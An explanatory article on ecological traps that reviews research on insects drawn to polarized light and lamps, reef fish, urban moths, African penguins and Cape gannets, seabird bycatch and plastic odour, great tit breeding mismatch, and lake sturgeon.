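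As in the mayfly experiments, the alternative was an imitation of water. The oil trapped the flies whichever tray they chose, so the experiment measured attraction, not loss of fitness. For evidence of harm, Robertson and colleagues rely on earlier reports that adults die at such surfaces and that eggs laid out of water dry up. They say it remains unclear whether polarized light pollution (artificial sources of this cue) has caused any insect population to decline.

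### Lamps above the asphalt

The same surfaces can attract insects at night if there is a lamp nearby. Many night-flying insects are thought to steer by the moon, and they fly toward lamps. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, found that lamps can make these false ponds more attractive as nesting sites, because lamplight becomes polarized when it reflects off asphalt. In some cases, however, the lamps caused insects to ignore polarized light.

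In *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, Száz, Horváth and colleagues (2015) studied how both kinds of light affected mayflies at a bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary. Females of this species fly upstream before laying eggs, which compensates for the downstream drift of eggs and larvae. At the bridge, they left the river for the lamps or landed directly on the road. Dead and egg-laying mayflies covered the asphalt in a layer several centimetres thick, and 99% of them were female. In a separate test above the river, horizontally polarized light attracted five to ten times as many mayflies as unpolarized light of the same intensity.

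This is better evidence of a harmful preference than the swarms at the creek, because these females were flying over suitable water when they turned away from it. Száz and colleagues also cite an earlier study of an unlit bridge, where females of another species stopped at the break in the river's reflection but then laid their eggs in the river. The comparison suggests that the lamps caused much of the harm, though the two species may behave differently.

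### Reef fish that settle under lights

Many coral reef fish drift in open water as larvae and then settle on a reef, often at a particular phase of the moon. For *Fatal Attraction*, Schligler, Norin and colleagues (2026) lit corals at night to imitate coastal light pollution. Up to eight times as many fish settled on the lit corals as on corals under natural conditions, but the survival of the new arrivals fell by half.

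Jules Schligler had described the work at a conference in Prague in 2024. ECO Magazine's *Artificial Light is a Deadly Siren Song for Young Fish* reports that the team divided 48 corals between natural light and night lighting about as strong as at beach resorts and under streetlights. The corals were off Mo'orea in French Polynesia, at 12 sites according to Nature World News (2024), and half of them had an underwater light. The researchers focused on two damselfish species, the yellowtail dascyllus and the blue-green chromis. At the time of the conference, the lit corals had attracted two to three times as many fish as the unlit ones, so the eightfold difference is probably a peak rather than an average.

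Schligler and colleagues attributed the extra deaths mainly to two effects of the light. It attracted predators as well as larvae, and it disrupted the daily rhythm of the young fish's resting metabolism. Fish also settled at a smaller size under the lights, and their arrival no longer followed the full moon. Survivors showed signs of compensating through changes in body condition and maximum metabolic rate, but not enough to make up for the higher mortality.

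Unlike the insect experiments, this study measured both where the animals settled and how well they survived. By Robertson and Hutto's criteria, it is good evidence for a severe trap, although survival soon after settling is only part of fitness. If eight times as many larvae settle on lit coral as on dark coral and survive at half the rate, the lit coral still ends up with four times as many young fish, so a diver who only counted fish would think it the better habitat. How much the population loses depends on how many of the larvae on lit coral would otherwise have settled on dark coral.

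The evidence that reef fish larvae prefer artificial light is weaker than the evidence that it harms them. Fobert, Besson and colleagues found that larvae avoided lit habitats. Fish that lived under the light for ten days after settling grew faster than the others but were more vulnerable to predators at night. If larvae generally avoid lit coral, the light is a hazard but not a trap. Differences in species and lighting may explain why the findings conflict.

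Longer exposure is harmful too. In *Long-term exposure to artificial light at night in the wild*, Schligler, Cortese and colleagues (2021) exposed young anemonefish in the lagoon of Mo'orea to light at night for 18 to 23 months, which reduced their survival and growth. The experiment directly measured harm in the wild but did not test where fish choose to settle.

### Surfaces that look less like water

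One way to protect water insects is to change the surface that attracts them. Mayflies and horseflies tend to treat a surface as water if its reflected light is more than about 15% polarized and the direction of polarization is within 10° of horizontal. A designer can therefore try to weaken the polarization or turn it away from the horizontal.

The best-known method is to divide a solar panel with narrow white lines, which polarize light weakly and break up the dark area. The environmental news site Enviweb summarizes a 2010 study by Horváth and colleagues, in which a white grid made panels less attractive to water insects, with an estimated 1.8% loss in performance. The study measured attraction but not reproduction or predation. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (Fritz, Horváth and colleagues, 2020) puts the loss of light-collecting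 area at 1% to 5%, depending on line width and density.

Anti-reflective glass makes a solar panel more efficient, but it can weaken the trap for some insects and strengthen it for others. Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016), in *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, compared matte and shiny glass over black card. In sunshine on a Hungarian horse farm, horseflies reacted less to the matte glass. In the shade beside a creek, the matte glass attracted no fewer midges than the shiny glass, and mayflies preferred it. Fritz and colleagues suggest that a similar glass may have looked like calm water to mayflies.

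Fritz and colleagues had more success with a plastic layer moulded from rose petals. Tiny cones on its surface scatter light, so the light it reflects is weakly polarized and, from most directions, not horizontally. Mayflies landed about 25 times as often on smooth black plastic as on the petal texture, and horseflies about 12 times as often. Mayflies laid eggs only on the smooth surfaces. The texture also reduces the light a solar panel loses to reflection, so owners have their own reason to use it. Fewer landings should mean fewer wasted eggs, but the researchers did not measure how many more offspring survived.

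### City moths that fly less to light

Natural selection could also weaken the response to light. Altermatt and Ebert looked for this in the spindle ermine, a small moth whose caterpillars feed on spindle trees, in *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution* (2016). Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues later measured the same moths and describe the experiment in detail in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* (2024).

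In a common-garden experiment, Altermatt and Ebert collected young caterpillars from five brightly lit urban populations and six dark rural ones in Switzerland and France, and raised them under the same laboratory conditions. They released the adults at one end of a walk-in cage nearly six metres long, with a light trap at the other end, and counted the catch after eight hours. The urban moths' flight-to-light response was 30% weaker than that of the rural moths.

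Because the caterpillars grew up under the same conditions, the difference is probably genetic. But they had hatched in the wild, so their mothers' condition or their own earliest experience could have influenced them, as Van de Schoot and colleagues point out. Raising two generations in the laboratory would help separate these effects from genetic ones.

Van de Schoot and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. Urban moths had slightly smaller wings (3.9% smaller in area among males), and females with smaller wings were less likely to fly to the light. City moths may therefore reach lamps less often because they move less in general, whether or not they see the lamps differently. Moving less could make it harder to reach other patches of habitat. The reduced movement may have evolved because spindle trees in cities can be scattered, so a moth that leaves one patch may not find another.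 The weaker attraction to lamps would then be a side effect.

Neither study compared how long urban and rural moths live near street lamps or how many offspring they leave. The benefit is inferred from the known dangers of lamps, such as exhaustion and predators. According to *Light exposed moths can't find the flame*, a digest of the original study, Altermatt and Ebert caution that moths may need several generations to benefit from efforts to reduce light pollution, because their behaviour has already evolved in response to it.

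## Seabirds that follow signs of food

Young African penguins swim to cold, plankton-rich water, where sardines and anchovies used to gather. The cue seems to have stayed the same while the fish disappeared. Asphalt, in contrast, misleads mayflies because it reflects light in a way that only water used to.

### Penguins and the missing sardines

African penguins breed on the coasts of Namibia and South Africa. Off Namibia, the sardine stock collapsed because of overfishing, and gobies and jellyfish replaced it. Off western South Africa, fishing and changes in temperature and salinity shifted sardine and anchovy spawning eastward from the mid-1990s, but the plankton stayed where it was.

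In *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap* (2017), Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues attached satellite transmitters to 54 juvenile penguins from eight colonies, which together held about 87% of the species. They tracked 43 of the birds in 2013 and the rest in the previous two years, covering about 3,000 days of travel in total. They chose birds heavier than 2.83 kg, so the results may not hold for the lightest fledglings.

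From May to July, juvenile penguins from the South African colonies fed where young anchovies were abundant. As winter went on, the anchovies moved south to spawn around Cape Agulhas, but the penguins went north to St Helena Bay and Namibia, where adult sardines used to be plentiful in spring. Only birds from the Eastern Cape, the easternmost breeding region, fed where energy-rich fish were still abundant.

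The penguins swam at about 57 centimetres per second in currents of about 15, and their direction did not match the current's, so they were not drifting. Compared with random positions at sea, they preferred water between 14.5 and 17.5 °C with about 11 milligrams of chlorophyll per cubic metre, a concentration that indicates dense plankton. They probably did not learn this preference from adults, which feed elsewhere and drive juveniles out of their groups. Sherley and colleagues suggest that the young birds may follow dimethyl sulfide, a gas that forms where small animals graze on plankton, but did not test this.

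The case for a trap combines the tracks with evidence from other birds and from models.

| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| Juveniles travel to cold, plankton-rich water | Satellite positions of 54 birds and satellite maps of the sea |
| They feed there | A statistical model that tells feeding from travelling by speed and turning |
| Few adult fish remain there | Acoustic surveys off South Africa; earlier reports of the sardine collapse off Namibia |
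| Few juveniles survive their first year | Earlier survival studies at Western Cape colonies |
| The trap has halved the number of breeding pairs | A population projection |

For the projection, Sherley and colleagues simulated the Western Cape population from 2004 to 2015 at two rates of juvenile survival. At 19%, the average after 2001, the population shrank by 21% a year to 2,531 pairs, close to the real decline. At 50%, the average before 2001, it shrank by 16% a year to 5,026 pairs. The claim that the trap halved the population comes from comparing these two results. Even without the trap, the simulated population collapsed, because only 74% of adults survived each year.

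The projection also attributes the whole fall in juvenile survival to where the young birds feed. But the 50% figure comes from a time when fish were more plentiful in general, so it may overstate how well juveniles would survive today if they fed elsewhere. Eastern Cape juveniles still reach good feeding grounds and would make a natural comparison, but nobody had counted survivors among the tracked birds. Sherley and colleagues gave them a survival rate of 51%, a value from earlier work that represents a stable population. The study is therefore strong evidence that young penguins choose water with few fish, but weaker evidence of how much better they would do elsewhere. In Mongabay's *Ecological trap ensnares endangered African penguins* (2017), the ecologist Hale, who had recently reviewed the evidence on ecological traps, called it the first empirical example of a trap in the ocean.

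Adults feed in better places, mostly on the central and eastern Agulhas Bank. How the survivors come to avoid the poor water is unknown, but Sherley told the science journalist Peek that they find their way south and then have chicks that get stuck in the same trap. A protected area of 10,000 square kilometres surrounds Namibia's breeding islands, but the juveniles feed outside it. Sherley and colleagues recommend that governments suspend fishing when stocks fall below a critical level. If the fish recovered, the penguins' old response would work again.

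### Gannets behind the trawlers

Cape gannets live on the same coast and normally dive for the same sardines and anchovies. Trawlers there catch hake, a lean fish that lives too deep for gannets to reach, and crews throw the guts overboard. A gannet that visits a trawler gets a meal for little effort and may learn to look for trawlers. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) presents this as a trap that learning creates. The first visit may be a good choice, but the habit leads birds to rely on food that does not suit their chicks.

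*Junk food for gannets* (Kaplan, 2008) describes the evidence of harm found by David Grémillet and colleagues. Over a year, they analysed what 444 gannets regurgitated on returning from the sea. From May to September, fishery waste made up more than 70% of the diet. This waste contains about half as much energy as the gannets' natural prey. Adults can live on it, but the researchers estimated that chicks were getting 29% less energy than they needed. Breeding success fell from 0.69 chicks per nest in the 1980s to 0.42 in 2004–2005 and 0.02 in 2005–2006.

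The parents seem to have searched for better food but mostly failed to find it. Data loggers on 14 adults showed that birds with chicks dived more often than birds without, and gannets have to dive for live fish but not for floating waste. Live prey still made up 20% or less of the diet.

A later study, *Are Cape gannets dependent upon fishery waste?* (Tew Kai, Benhamou and colleagues, 2013), supports this interpretation. It compared GPS tracks of breeding gannets from Malgas Island with fish surveys and the positions of fishing vessels.

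| Breeding season | Sardines and anchovies | Gannet trips classed as offshore, where trawlers work |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Abundant | 0 of 26 |
| 2005–2006 | Scarce | 25 of 36 |
| 2009–2010 | Intermediate | 1 of 20 |

Gannets stayed near trawlers more than chance would predict only in the poor season, and Tew Kai and colleagues conclude that the dependence is reversible. The tracks indicate that the birds leave the trawlers when there is something better to eat, so they don't have to learn to avoid them. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* suggests, in contrast, that the birds are stuck because they would have to learn to avoid something that rewards them.

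In 2005, then, waste may have been the best food within reach of the colony. If so, eating it was not a trap. The sardines and anchovies had moved east, but the gannets, which tend to return to the same nest site every year, stayed. If a pair could have raised more chicks by moving, the trap is more likely to have been their loyalty to the nest site than their visits to trawlers. Waste may also contribute to that loyalty, since adults that can survive on it have less reason to leave.

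Judging fitness by breeding success in one bad year also exaggerates the loss. Tew Kai and colleagues note that adults that eat waste survive well, and a long-lived bird that loses its chicks can breed again.

Gulls that feed at landfills can raise chicks in poorer condition without lowering the chicks' survival after fledging. McCoy (2026), in *Anthropogenic food subsidies shape parental foraging and offspring development*, reports on yellow-legged gulls from five Mediterranean colonies, using GPS tracks of 56 adults and 79 juveniles and growth measurements of 257 nestlings. Parents that used landfills more made fewer and shorter foraging trips. Chicks from colonies with high landfill use left the nest in poorer condition and started to disperse later, but they survived just as well after fledging. The study found no loss of surviving young that would outweigh the time parents saved.

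### When bait is worth the risk

Taking food from fishing boats can also kill the adult. Longline crews set lines with many baited hooks, and a bird that seizes the bait may be caught and drown, an accidental catch known as bycatch. In *When easy food becomes risky*, Anguita (2026) describes a computer model of birds that choose whether to take such food, and calls this a compensatory ecological trap because the gains from the food may or may not make up for the deaths.

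Each simulated bird moves around a map, spending energy on travel and gaining it by feeding. It remembers how well it has fed and uses this to decide where to go next. Food near boats is abundant and predictable, so birds that feed there can build up reserves and raise more young, but they also run a higher risk of death. A harmful preference can arise when good meals draw birds back to high-risk places, even though Anguita and colleagues did not build one into the model.

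Birds cannot learn from experience that feeding at boats is dangerous, because those that swallow a hook die. The survivors remember a meal, so boats seem safer to them than they are.

In the model, food from boats helped populations grow when the risk of death was low. Once the risk passed a threshold, populations declined because the food kept drawing birds into danger. Slow-living birds such as albatrosses were more vulnerable than faster-living ones.

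A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows why life history matters. Suppose that a bird survives each year with probability *s* and adds *f* new breeders to the population per year. Boat food raises *f* by a fraction *g*, and hooks kill a fraction *h* of the birds that would otherwise have survived. Taking bait is worthwhile when the extra recruits outnumber the extra deaths:

*gf* > *hs*, or *h* < *gf*/*s*.

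The table assumes that boat food raises recruitment by 20% in both kinds of bird.

| | Slow-living bird | Faster-living bird |
|---|---|---|
| Annual survival without bait (*s*) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| New breeders per bird per year without bait (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Extra recruits from bait (*gf*) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Hook risk at which gain and loss are equal | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| Population change per year if the hook risk is 3% | About −2% | About +4% |

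An albatross produces so few young that a 20% increase adds very little, and if it dies it loses many future breeding seasons. Taking bait from a boat can therefore be a mistake for an albatross even when the same risk is worth taking for a shorter-lived bird that produces more young.

Whether following boats is a trap therefore depends on the level of risk. Below the threshold, following boats is the best choice even though it kills some birds. Above the threshold, a bird that avoids boats would leave more offspring, so birds that still prefer boats are in a severe trap. Calling both cases a "compensatory trap" obscures this difference.

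A declining population does not show that following boats is a trap either. If fishing has removed most of the natural prey, a bird that avoids boats may starve, and the bait may be the least bad option. Researchers can directly compare birds with and without boat food in the model. In the wild, they would need to compare survival and breeding between birds from the same colony that do and do not follow boats.

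The field evidence is less direct. Before building the model, Anguita compared species and found that slow-living seabirds such as albatrosses tend both to use food from fisheries and to be vulnerable to bycatch. El Mostrador's *Pesquerías pueden transformarse en trampas ecológicas para las aves marinas* (2026) reports the same pattern across 341 species. This fits the model but does not show that food from fisheries draws individual birds into harm. Slow-living species would suffer more from bycatch even if they visited boats no more often than other species.

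The danger also changes over the year. Quiñones (2026), in *Seabird response to bait in the artisanal longline fishery targeting sharks*, observed seabirds from a 12-metre boat off southern Peru in April, June and October 2024. Birds attacked the bait most aggressively in April and June, and competition between species increased this aggression in winter. White-chinned petrels were by far the most numerous, averaging 58 birds per observation unit in April. Attacks measure exposure to hooks rather than deaths, but the seasonal difference suggests that a bird could learn to visit boats in a quiet month and keep visiting them in a more dangerous month.

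### The smell of plastic

Dimethyl sulfide, the gas that may guide young penguins, also attracts many petrels and shearwaters. It is normally a useful cue. Owen, Saeki and colleagues (2021), in *Natural dimethyl sulfide gradients would lead marine predators to higher prey biomass*, found that an animal following the gas's natural gradient would reach more prey.

In 2016 Matthew Savoca and colleagues proposed that drifting plastic produces the same cue. They left small, clean beads of three common plastics in the sea off California. Science News' *Ocean plastic emits chemical that tricks seabirds into eating trash* reports that the beads had gathered grime after a couple of weeks. The weathered beads gave off dimethyl sulfide. The team then compared species of petrels, albatrosses and their relatives. Those that track the gas were nearly six times as likely to eat plastic as those that do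 not, according to *Why do seabirds eat plastic?* (2016), a press release from the University of California, Davis. Cooper, in *Creating an olfactory trap*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that plastic creates "an olfactory trap for susceptible marine wildlife".

Neither the study's chemical analysis nor its comparison of species tested whether birds swallow plastic because of its smell. Species that track dimethyl sulfide may also differ from the others in where they feed, what they eat or how long plastic stays in their stomachs. Any of these differences could produce the same correlation.

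Dell'Ariccia and colleagues criticized the comparison in a 2017 comment. They found the idea appealing, but argued that Savoca's team had misclassified some species and made questionable choices about which variables to include. They also thought the team had focused too much on whether a species nests in burrows, and too little on other traits that might better explain plastic eating. They objected to the suggestion that manufacturers make plastic more resistant to fouling, which they considered an environmental risk. In a published reply, Savoca and colleagues defended their conclusion that attraction to dimethyl sulfide helps explain which species eat plastic.

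The criticism does not affect the chemical result, so the dispute is mainly about how much the smell matters to birds. Offering wild seabirds clean and weathered plastic of the same shape and colour would test this more directly than another comparison of species.

In *Anosmia impairs homing orientation but not foraging behaviour in free-ranging shearwaters*, Scopoli's shearwaters without a sense of smell had trouble finding their way home but still found food. Memory and sight may have been enough over the short study. Smell could still lead shearwaters into a trap, since a cue can mislead an animal that could manage without it, but they could also pick up plastic by sight.

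Stomach contents are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Microplastic pollution in marine ecosystems*, a review that repeats the claim about smell, cites a study that found plastic in 40 of 45 Cory's shearwaters, all 5 Madeiran storm-petrels and 6 of 20 yellow-legged gulls. The difference fits the smell hypothesis, but these birds feed in different places. McCoy found that gulls swallow more human-made material when they use landfills more, so some of their plastic probably comes from land.

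Researchers also lack good maps of the smell itself. Liu, Benitez-Paez and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned dimethyl sulphide (DMS) for the North Atlantic*, write that seabirds can travel hundreds of kilometres in a day and that existing data on the gas are poorly suited to testing how they navigate. To support studies of bird movement, they estimated DMS levels from 2002 to 2024. Better maps could show whether birds follow the gas over long distances, but not why a bird swallows a piece of plastic when it arrives. If plastic drifts among real prey, following the smell may still be the best way to find food, and the harmful mistake would be in choosing what to eat there.

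## Great tits and the timing of spring

Great tits still find caterpillars for their chicks, but in some woods the supply peaks too early for them. These small songbirds use the warmth of early spring to decide when to lay. A warm early spring still means early caterpillars, but the number of days between the warmth and the caterpillar peak has changed. Biologists call the timing of seasonal events phenology. A phenological mismatch is a gap between when an animal needs the most food and when that food is most abundant.

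### Laying a month ahead

Caterpillars and other moth larvae can make up more than 80% of a great tit nestling's diet, according to López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population*. These larvae are plentiful in oak woods for only a short time in late spring.

A female has to lay well before the caterpillar peak, so she cannot observe it when she lays. She lays nine or ten eggs, one a day, and incubates them for 12 or 13 days, and her chicks need the most food when they are about ten days old. Ramakers, Gienapp and Visser (2018), in *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, put the best laying date at about 33 days before the peak.

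Temperature is a useful guide because caterpillars develop faster in warm weather. In experiments, captive great tits respond directly to average temperature and to how fast it rises. But they respond differently from wild birds exposed to the same temperatures, so wild birds probably use other cues too, such as the opening of tree buds.

Visser, van Noordwijk and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *Warmer springs lead to mistimed reproduction in great tits (Parus major)* that climate change can affect the weeks when a bird decides when to breed and the weeks when its chicks need food differently. A bird that still responds to temperature in the old way then breeds at the wrong time.

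### How warming opens a gap

Suppose that in a spring with average temperatures, the birds lay on 25 April and the caterpillars peak on 28 May, exactly 33 days later. Let *E* be how many degrees warmer than average it is in the weeks before laying, and *S* the same for the weeks in which the caterpillars grow. If laying advances by 3 days per degree and the caterpillar peak by 5, then

laying date = 25 April − 3*E*

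caterpillar peak = 28 May − 5*S*

mismatch = laying date + 33 days − caterpillar peak = 5*S* − 3*E*.

If both periods warm equally, the mismatch grows by 2 days per degree. In a spring that is two degrees warmer throughout, the birds lay on 19 April and their chicks need the most food on 22 May, but the caterpillars peak on 18 May.

The two periods may also warm at different rates, which can widen the gap or close it.

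| Warming before laying (*E*) | Warming while caterpillars grow (*S*) | Laying advances by | Caterpillar peak advances by | Change in mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1 °C | 3 days | 5 days | 2 days larger |
| 1 °C | 2 °C | 3 days | 10 days | 7 days larger |
| 2 °C | 1 °C | 6 days | 5 days | 1 day smaller |

Unequal warming across the spring would cause a mismatch even if birds and caterpillars responded equally to each degree of warming, because a female that has already laid her eggs can do little to adjust to a hot May.

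### The Hoge Veluwe

Dutch researchers have studied great tits in nest boxes since 1955. The Netherlands Institute of Ecology (NIOO-KNAW) describes this as the world's longest-running study of individually recognizable animals on its page *Long-term nest box research offers insight into trends in nature*. At one site, the Hoge Veluwe national park, the researchers also collect caterpillar droppings that fall from the trees, to find out when caterpillars are most abundant.

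Visser and colleagues reported in 1998 that laying dates there had not advanced over 23 years, although selection for early laying had become stronger. *Recent natural variability in global warming weakened phenological mismatch* (Visser, Lindner and colleagues, 2021) extended the series to 1973–2020 and found that laying had advanced by about 0.25 days a year, or 12 days in total. The estimate for 1973–1995 alone was similar, at 0.22 days a year, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Laying dates had probably been advancing all along, and the first study was too short to detect it.

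*Population Growth in a Wild Bird Is Buffered Against Phenological Mismatch* (Reed, 2013) reports that the caterpillar peak had advanced in response to warming at more than twice the rate of laying. Each extra degree in late spring, after the birds had laid, increased the mismatch by about 3 days.

In the longer series, the birds laid 3.3 days earlier for each degree warmer it was between 11 March and 20 April, and the caterpillars peaked 6.0 days earlier for each degree warmer it was between 6 March and 14 May. These slopes are similar to the 3 and 5 in the example, but they are based on temperatures over different periods, so subtracting one from the other does not give the growth in mismatch per degree.

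Ramakers and colleagues made a fairer comparison by plotting both the actual and the best laying date against the temperature that the birds respond to. The best date advanced by 3.2 days per degree and the actual date by 3.3, so the birds' response was about as steep as it should have been. But at any given early-spring temperature, the best date was about 8 days earlier in both 1988–2001 and 2002–2016 than in 1973–1987. This fits the second cause, in which the later weeks warm more than the earlier ones. The cue remained informative, and a bird could have corrected the error by laying 8 days earlier at every temperature.

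### Why the birds have not evolved out of it

Selection could change a reaction norm's slope (days per degree) or its elevation (the laying date at an average temperature). Nussey, Postma and colleagues reported in *Selection on heritable phenotypic plasticity in a wild bird population* (2005) that females in a Dutch population differed in slope, that the differences were partly heritable, and that selection for highly plastic birds had intensified over 32 years. This suggested that the population might evolve a stronger response to temperature.

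Ramakers and colleagues reanalysed the Hoge Veluwe birds with data on 4,890 broods from 3,028 females and found almost no variation in slope. They traced the earlier result to the 2005 model's assumption that laying dates vary equally at all temperatures. Laying dates vary more in warm years than in cold ones, and the model misattributed the extra variation to differences between individual birds. In simulations, this kind of error often produced false positives. Using the new method, they did find individual differences in slope among great tits on the Dutch island of Vlieland, so the method can detect such differences.

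The elevation of the reaction norm does vary genetically at the Hoge Veluwe, and selection favoured earlier laying in 1988–2001. Even so, Ramakers and colleagues predicted an evolutionary shift of only about 2 days by 2016, whereas the best laying date had moved by 8 days. The predicted shift was small because laying date has low heritability, a generation takes about two years, and only females lay, which halves the response to selection. The observed reaction norms showed no distinct shift.

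Breeding experiments also suggest that evolution will be slow. NIOO-KNAW's *Early birds of the future* describes how researchers selected great tits for early or late laying and took their eggs to the Hoge Veluwe. Offspring from the early line laid earlier than those from the late line, but not significantly earlier than wild birds, and they bred no more successfully. Because they laid at about the same time as the wild birds, the result is weak evidence about whether laying earlier would be an advantage.

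Warming also disrupted the timing of the winter moth, one of the main caterpillar species, whose caterpillars need to hatch when oak buds open. The moth adapted more successfully. Ramakers and colleagues cite work on three Dutch populations that evolved a new hatching date and restored the match.

### A pause in the Dutch mismatch

The mismatch at the Hoge Veluwe was greatest around 1998 and then eased. Early spring kept warming, so the birds kept laying earlier, but warming slowed in the weeks that affect caterpillar timing, and the caterpillar peak stopped getting earlier (the last row of the table above). Selection for early laying weakened significantly, although the trend in the mismatch was not statistically significant. Selection also weakened more than the smaller mismatch could explain. Visser and colleagues tested five possible reasons, including winter food and competition among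 fledglings, but none accounted for it.

They expect the pause to be temporary. Under a high-emissions scenario, they project a mismatch of about 15 days by 2100, which would make an average year as bad as 2007, the most extreme on record. If warming stays within the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5 to 2 °C, the projected mismatch levels off after 2050 and is 7 to 9 days in 2100. These figures assume that birds and caterpillars will keep responding to temperature as they do now.

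### Wytham Woods

Researchers have studied great tits at Wytham Woods, near Oxford, since 1947. In *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity in Response to Climate Change*, Charmantier, McCleery and colleagues (2008) analysed 47 years of data and found that the population had tracked the changing environment very closely because individual females adjusted their laying dates. The females barely differed in how they responded. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity* reports that laying dates shifted by 5.0 days per degree for the same female in different years, and by 4.3 days per degree between females that experienced different temperatures. The similarity suggests that the shift was mostly due to plasticity rather than evolution.

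López-Idiáquez and colleagues have extended the series to cover 1965–2023 and more than 12,000 breeding attempts. The birds lay 16.5 days earlier than they did in 1965. The researchers' measure of winter moth timing, the date by which half of the season's caterpillars have dropped from the oaks to pupate, has advanced by about 16 days, so the mismatch has not changed.

Although the breeding season as a whole warmed by 1.9 °C, the temperature during each bird's own laying, incubation and chick-rearing stayed the same. This alone does not show that the birds benefit, because any bird that lays when the woods reach a certain temperature will experience a stable temperature while laying. The better evidence is that females raised the most fledglings when the temperature during laying was about 11.6 °C, close to what they typically experienced. This relationship weakened once the researchers accounted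 for caterpillar timing, so part of the benefit probably comes from breeding in better time with the caterpillar supply.

Laying can be mistimed in single years even when the average timing is stable. *The evolution of labile traits in sex‐ and age‐structured populations* notes that laying at Wytham fluctuates relative to the caterpillar peak. *Incubation behavior adjustments, driven by ambient temperature variation, improve synchrony* reports that females can make up for some of the error after laying by adjusting their incubation to the temperature, which brings hatching closer to the peak. They can adjust more in cool weather than in warm weather, probably because delaying hatching is easier than speeding up development. This may be why López-Idiáquez and colleagues found that mismatch rose more steeply when the laying period was too warm than when it was too cold.

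### Why the two populations differ

| | Hoge Veluwe | Wytham Woods |
|---|---|---|
| Years of laying data | 1973–2020 | 1965–2023 |
| Advance in laying | 0.25 days a year | 0.28 days a year |
| Change in laying per degree | 3.3 days | 5.0 days |
| Caterpillar timing | Advanced quickly, then stopped advancing | Advanced by 0.27 days a year |
| Mismatch | Grew until about 1998, then eased | No overall change |

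Laying dates advanced at almost the same rate in both places, so the main difference is in the timing of the caterpillars. At Wytham, the caterpillars advanced at the same rate as the birds, perhaps because similar temperatures affect both. At the Hoge Veluwe, late spring warmed faster than early spring for a time, and the caterpillars advanced faster than the birds.

The steeper response at Wytham may also have helped, but the two slopes are hard to compare because the studies measured temperature over different periods. A steeper response would not have solved the Dutch birds' problem, since their slope was already about right. The English birds seem to have been luckier in how their spring warmed. If late spring at Wytham began to warm faster than early spring, the same response would probably produce a mismatch there too.

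### Fewer fledglings but as many breeders

Reed used 4,177 breeding records from 2,616 females over 38 years to test whether the Dutch population shrank in years of large mismatch, as might be expected. Population growth was no lower in years when the birds bred late relative to the caterpillars. Reed also measured each female's contribution to the next year's population, counting her own survival and the daughters that later bred. Breeding density and the supply of beech nuts, an important winter food, affected this contribution, but mismatch had no statistically significant effect. A small effect is still possible, because the estimate's standard error is compatible with a contribution up to about 13% lower when mismatch is one standard deviation above average.

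Part of the explanation is that laying dates span a longer period than the caterpillar peak, so some females mistime their broods every year. In years when the population bred early relative to the peak, females with intermediate laying dates raised the most young. When it bred late, the earliest females did best and the latest did worst. This shift strengthened selection for early laying, but the average number of young raised fell very little.

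The other part is competition. Large mismatches reduce the number of fledglings, but each fledgling then has fewer competitors and is more likely to survive to breed. To use invented numbers, 1,000 fledglings with a 10% chance of surviving would produce 100 new breeders, as would 800 fledglings with a 12.5% chance. In the Dutch data, the number of new breeders was unrelated to the number of fledglings the year before.

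This compensation has limits. Reed simulated the population over the next century, assuming that the mismatch would increase and the birds would not evolve. The population declined gradually when the survival of young depended on density as it had in the past, and substantially faster when survival did not depend on density.

Late broods might also limit the damage by eating other food. In *The Spring Phenology of Arboreal Beetles and Spiders*, Bialy, Shutt and colleagues (2026) examined the seasonal timing of two possible substitutes at 44 woodland sites in Scotland. Any substitute would have to replace a large share of the nestlings' diet.

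A population can be stable even if many of its members are in a trap, and at the Hoge Veluwe a late female would apparently do better by laying earlier. Early females may be healthier or have better territories, in which case a late female would gain nothing by laying sooner. Ramakers and colleagues consider this bias small, because estimates based on genetic differences are similar to those based on observed laying dates. Laying early might also exhaust the mother when food is still scarce, but in Reed's data the latest females were the least likely to survive in years of late breeding. The Hoge Veluwe therefore seems to have been a mild trap for many females, at least in the 1990s, while the average female at Wytham does not seem to be in one.

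### Lake sturgeon and the moon

A cue can also fail when warming shortens the time between a decision and its outcome. Lake sturgeon, large North American fish, spawn in rivers when the water warms, and early spawners also tend to spawn around the new moon. Their young start feeding and drift downstream about 30 days later, roughly one lunar cycle, so they tend to drift in the dark of the next new moon. In warmer water they develop faster and may drift under a bright moon. One earlier study found that larvae were ready 13.5 days sooner at 18.3 °C than at 15.4 °C.

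In *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, Riedy, Wassink and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect survival. They raised eggs from eight families at 10 °C or 18 °C, then released the larvae into artificial streams with two rock bass, which eat them. They varied the light and the number of other prey over 64 one-hour trials. Larvae from the colder water were longer (21.9 mm versus 19.1 mm).

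According to the fitted model, when other prey were plentiful, about 69% of the larger larvae survived in the dark and 43% in simulated moonlight, while 19% of the smaller larvae survived in moonlight. The abundance of other prey affected survival even more than light or size did. When other prey were scarce, only about 17% of the larger larvae survived in the dark, probably because the bass had little else to eat.

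The experiment shows that warm water and moonlight can together harm larvae whose parents followed a cue that used to be useful. It did not test whether the parents would leave more young by spawning at another time, so it is evidence that lake sturgeon risk falling into a trap in the future, but not that they are already in one.

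## Cuckoos and their hosts: cues imitated for another's gain

The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, a species that lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, called hosts, and leaves them to raise its young. A young cuckoo survives by misleading its hosts into feeding it, so natural selection can improve the cues it gives them, whereas roads, fishing boats and warm springs mislead animals by accident. Much of the research on the common cuckoo concerns reed warblers, small songbirds that nest in reed beds.

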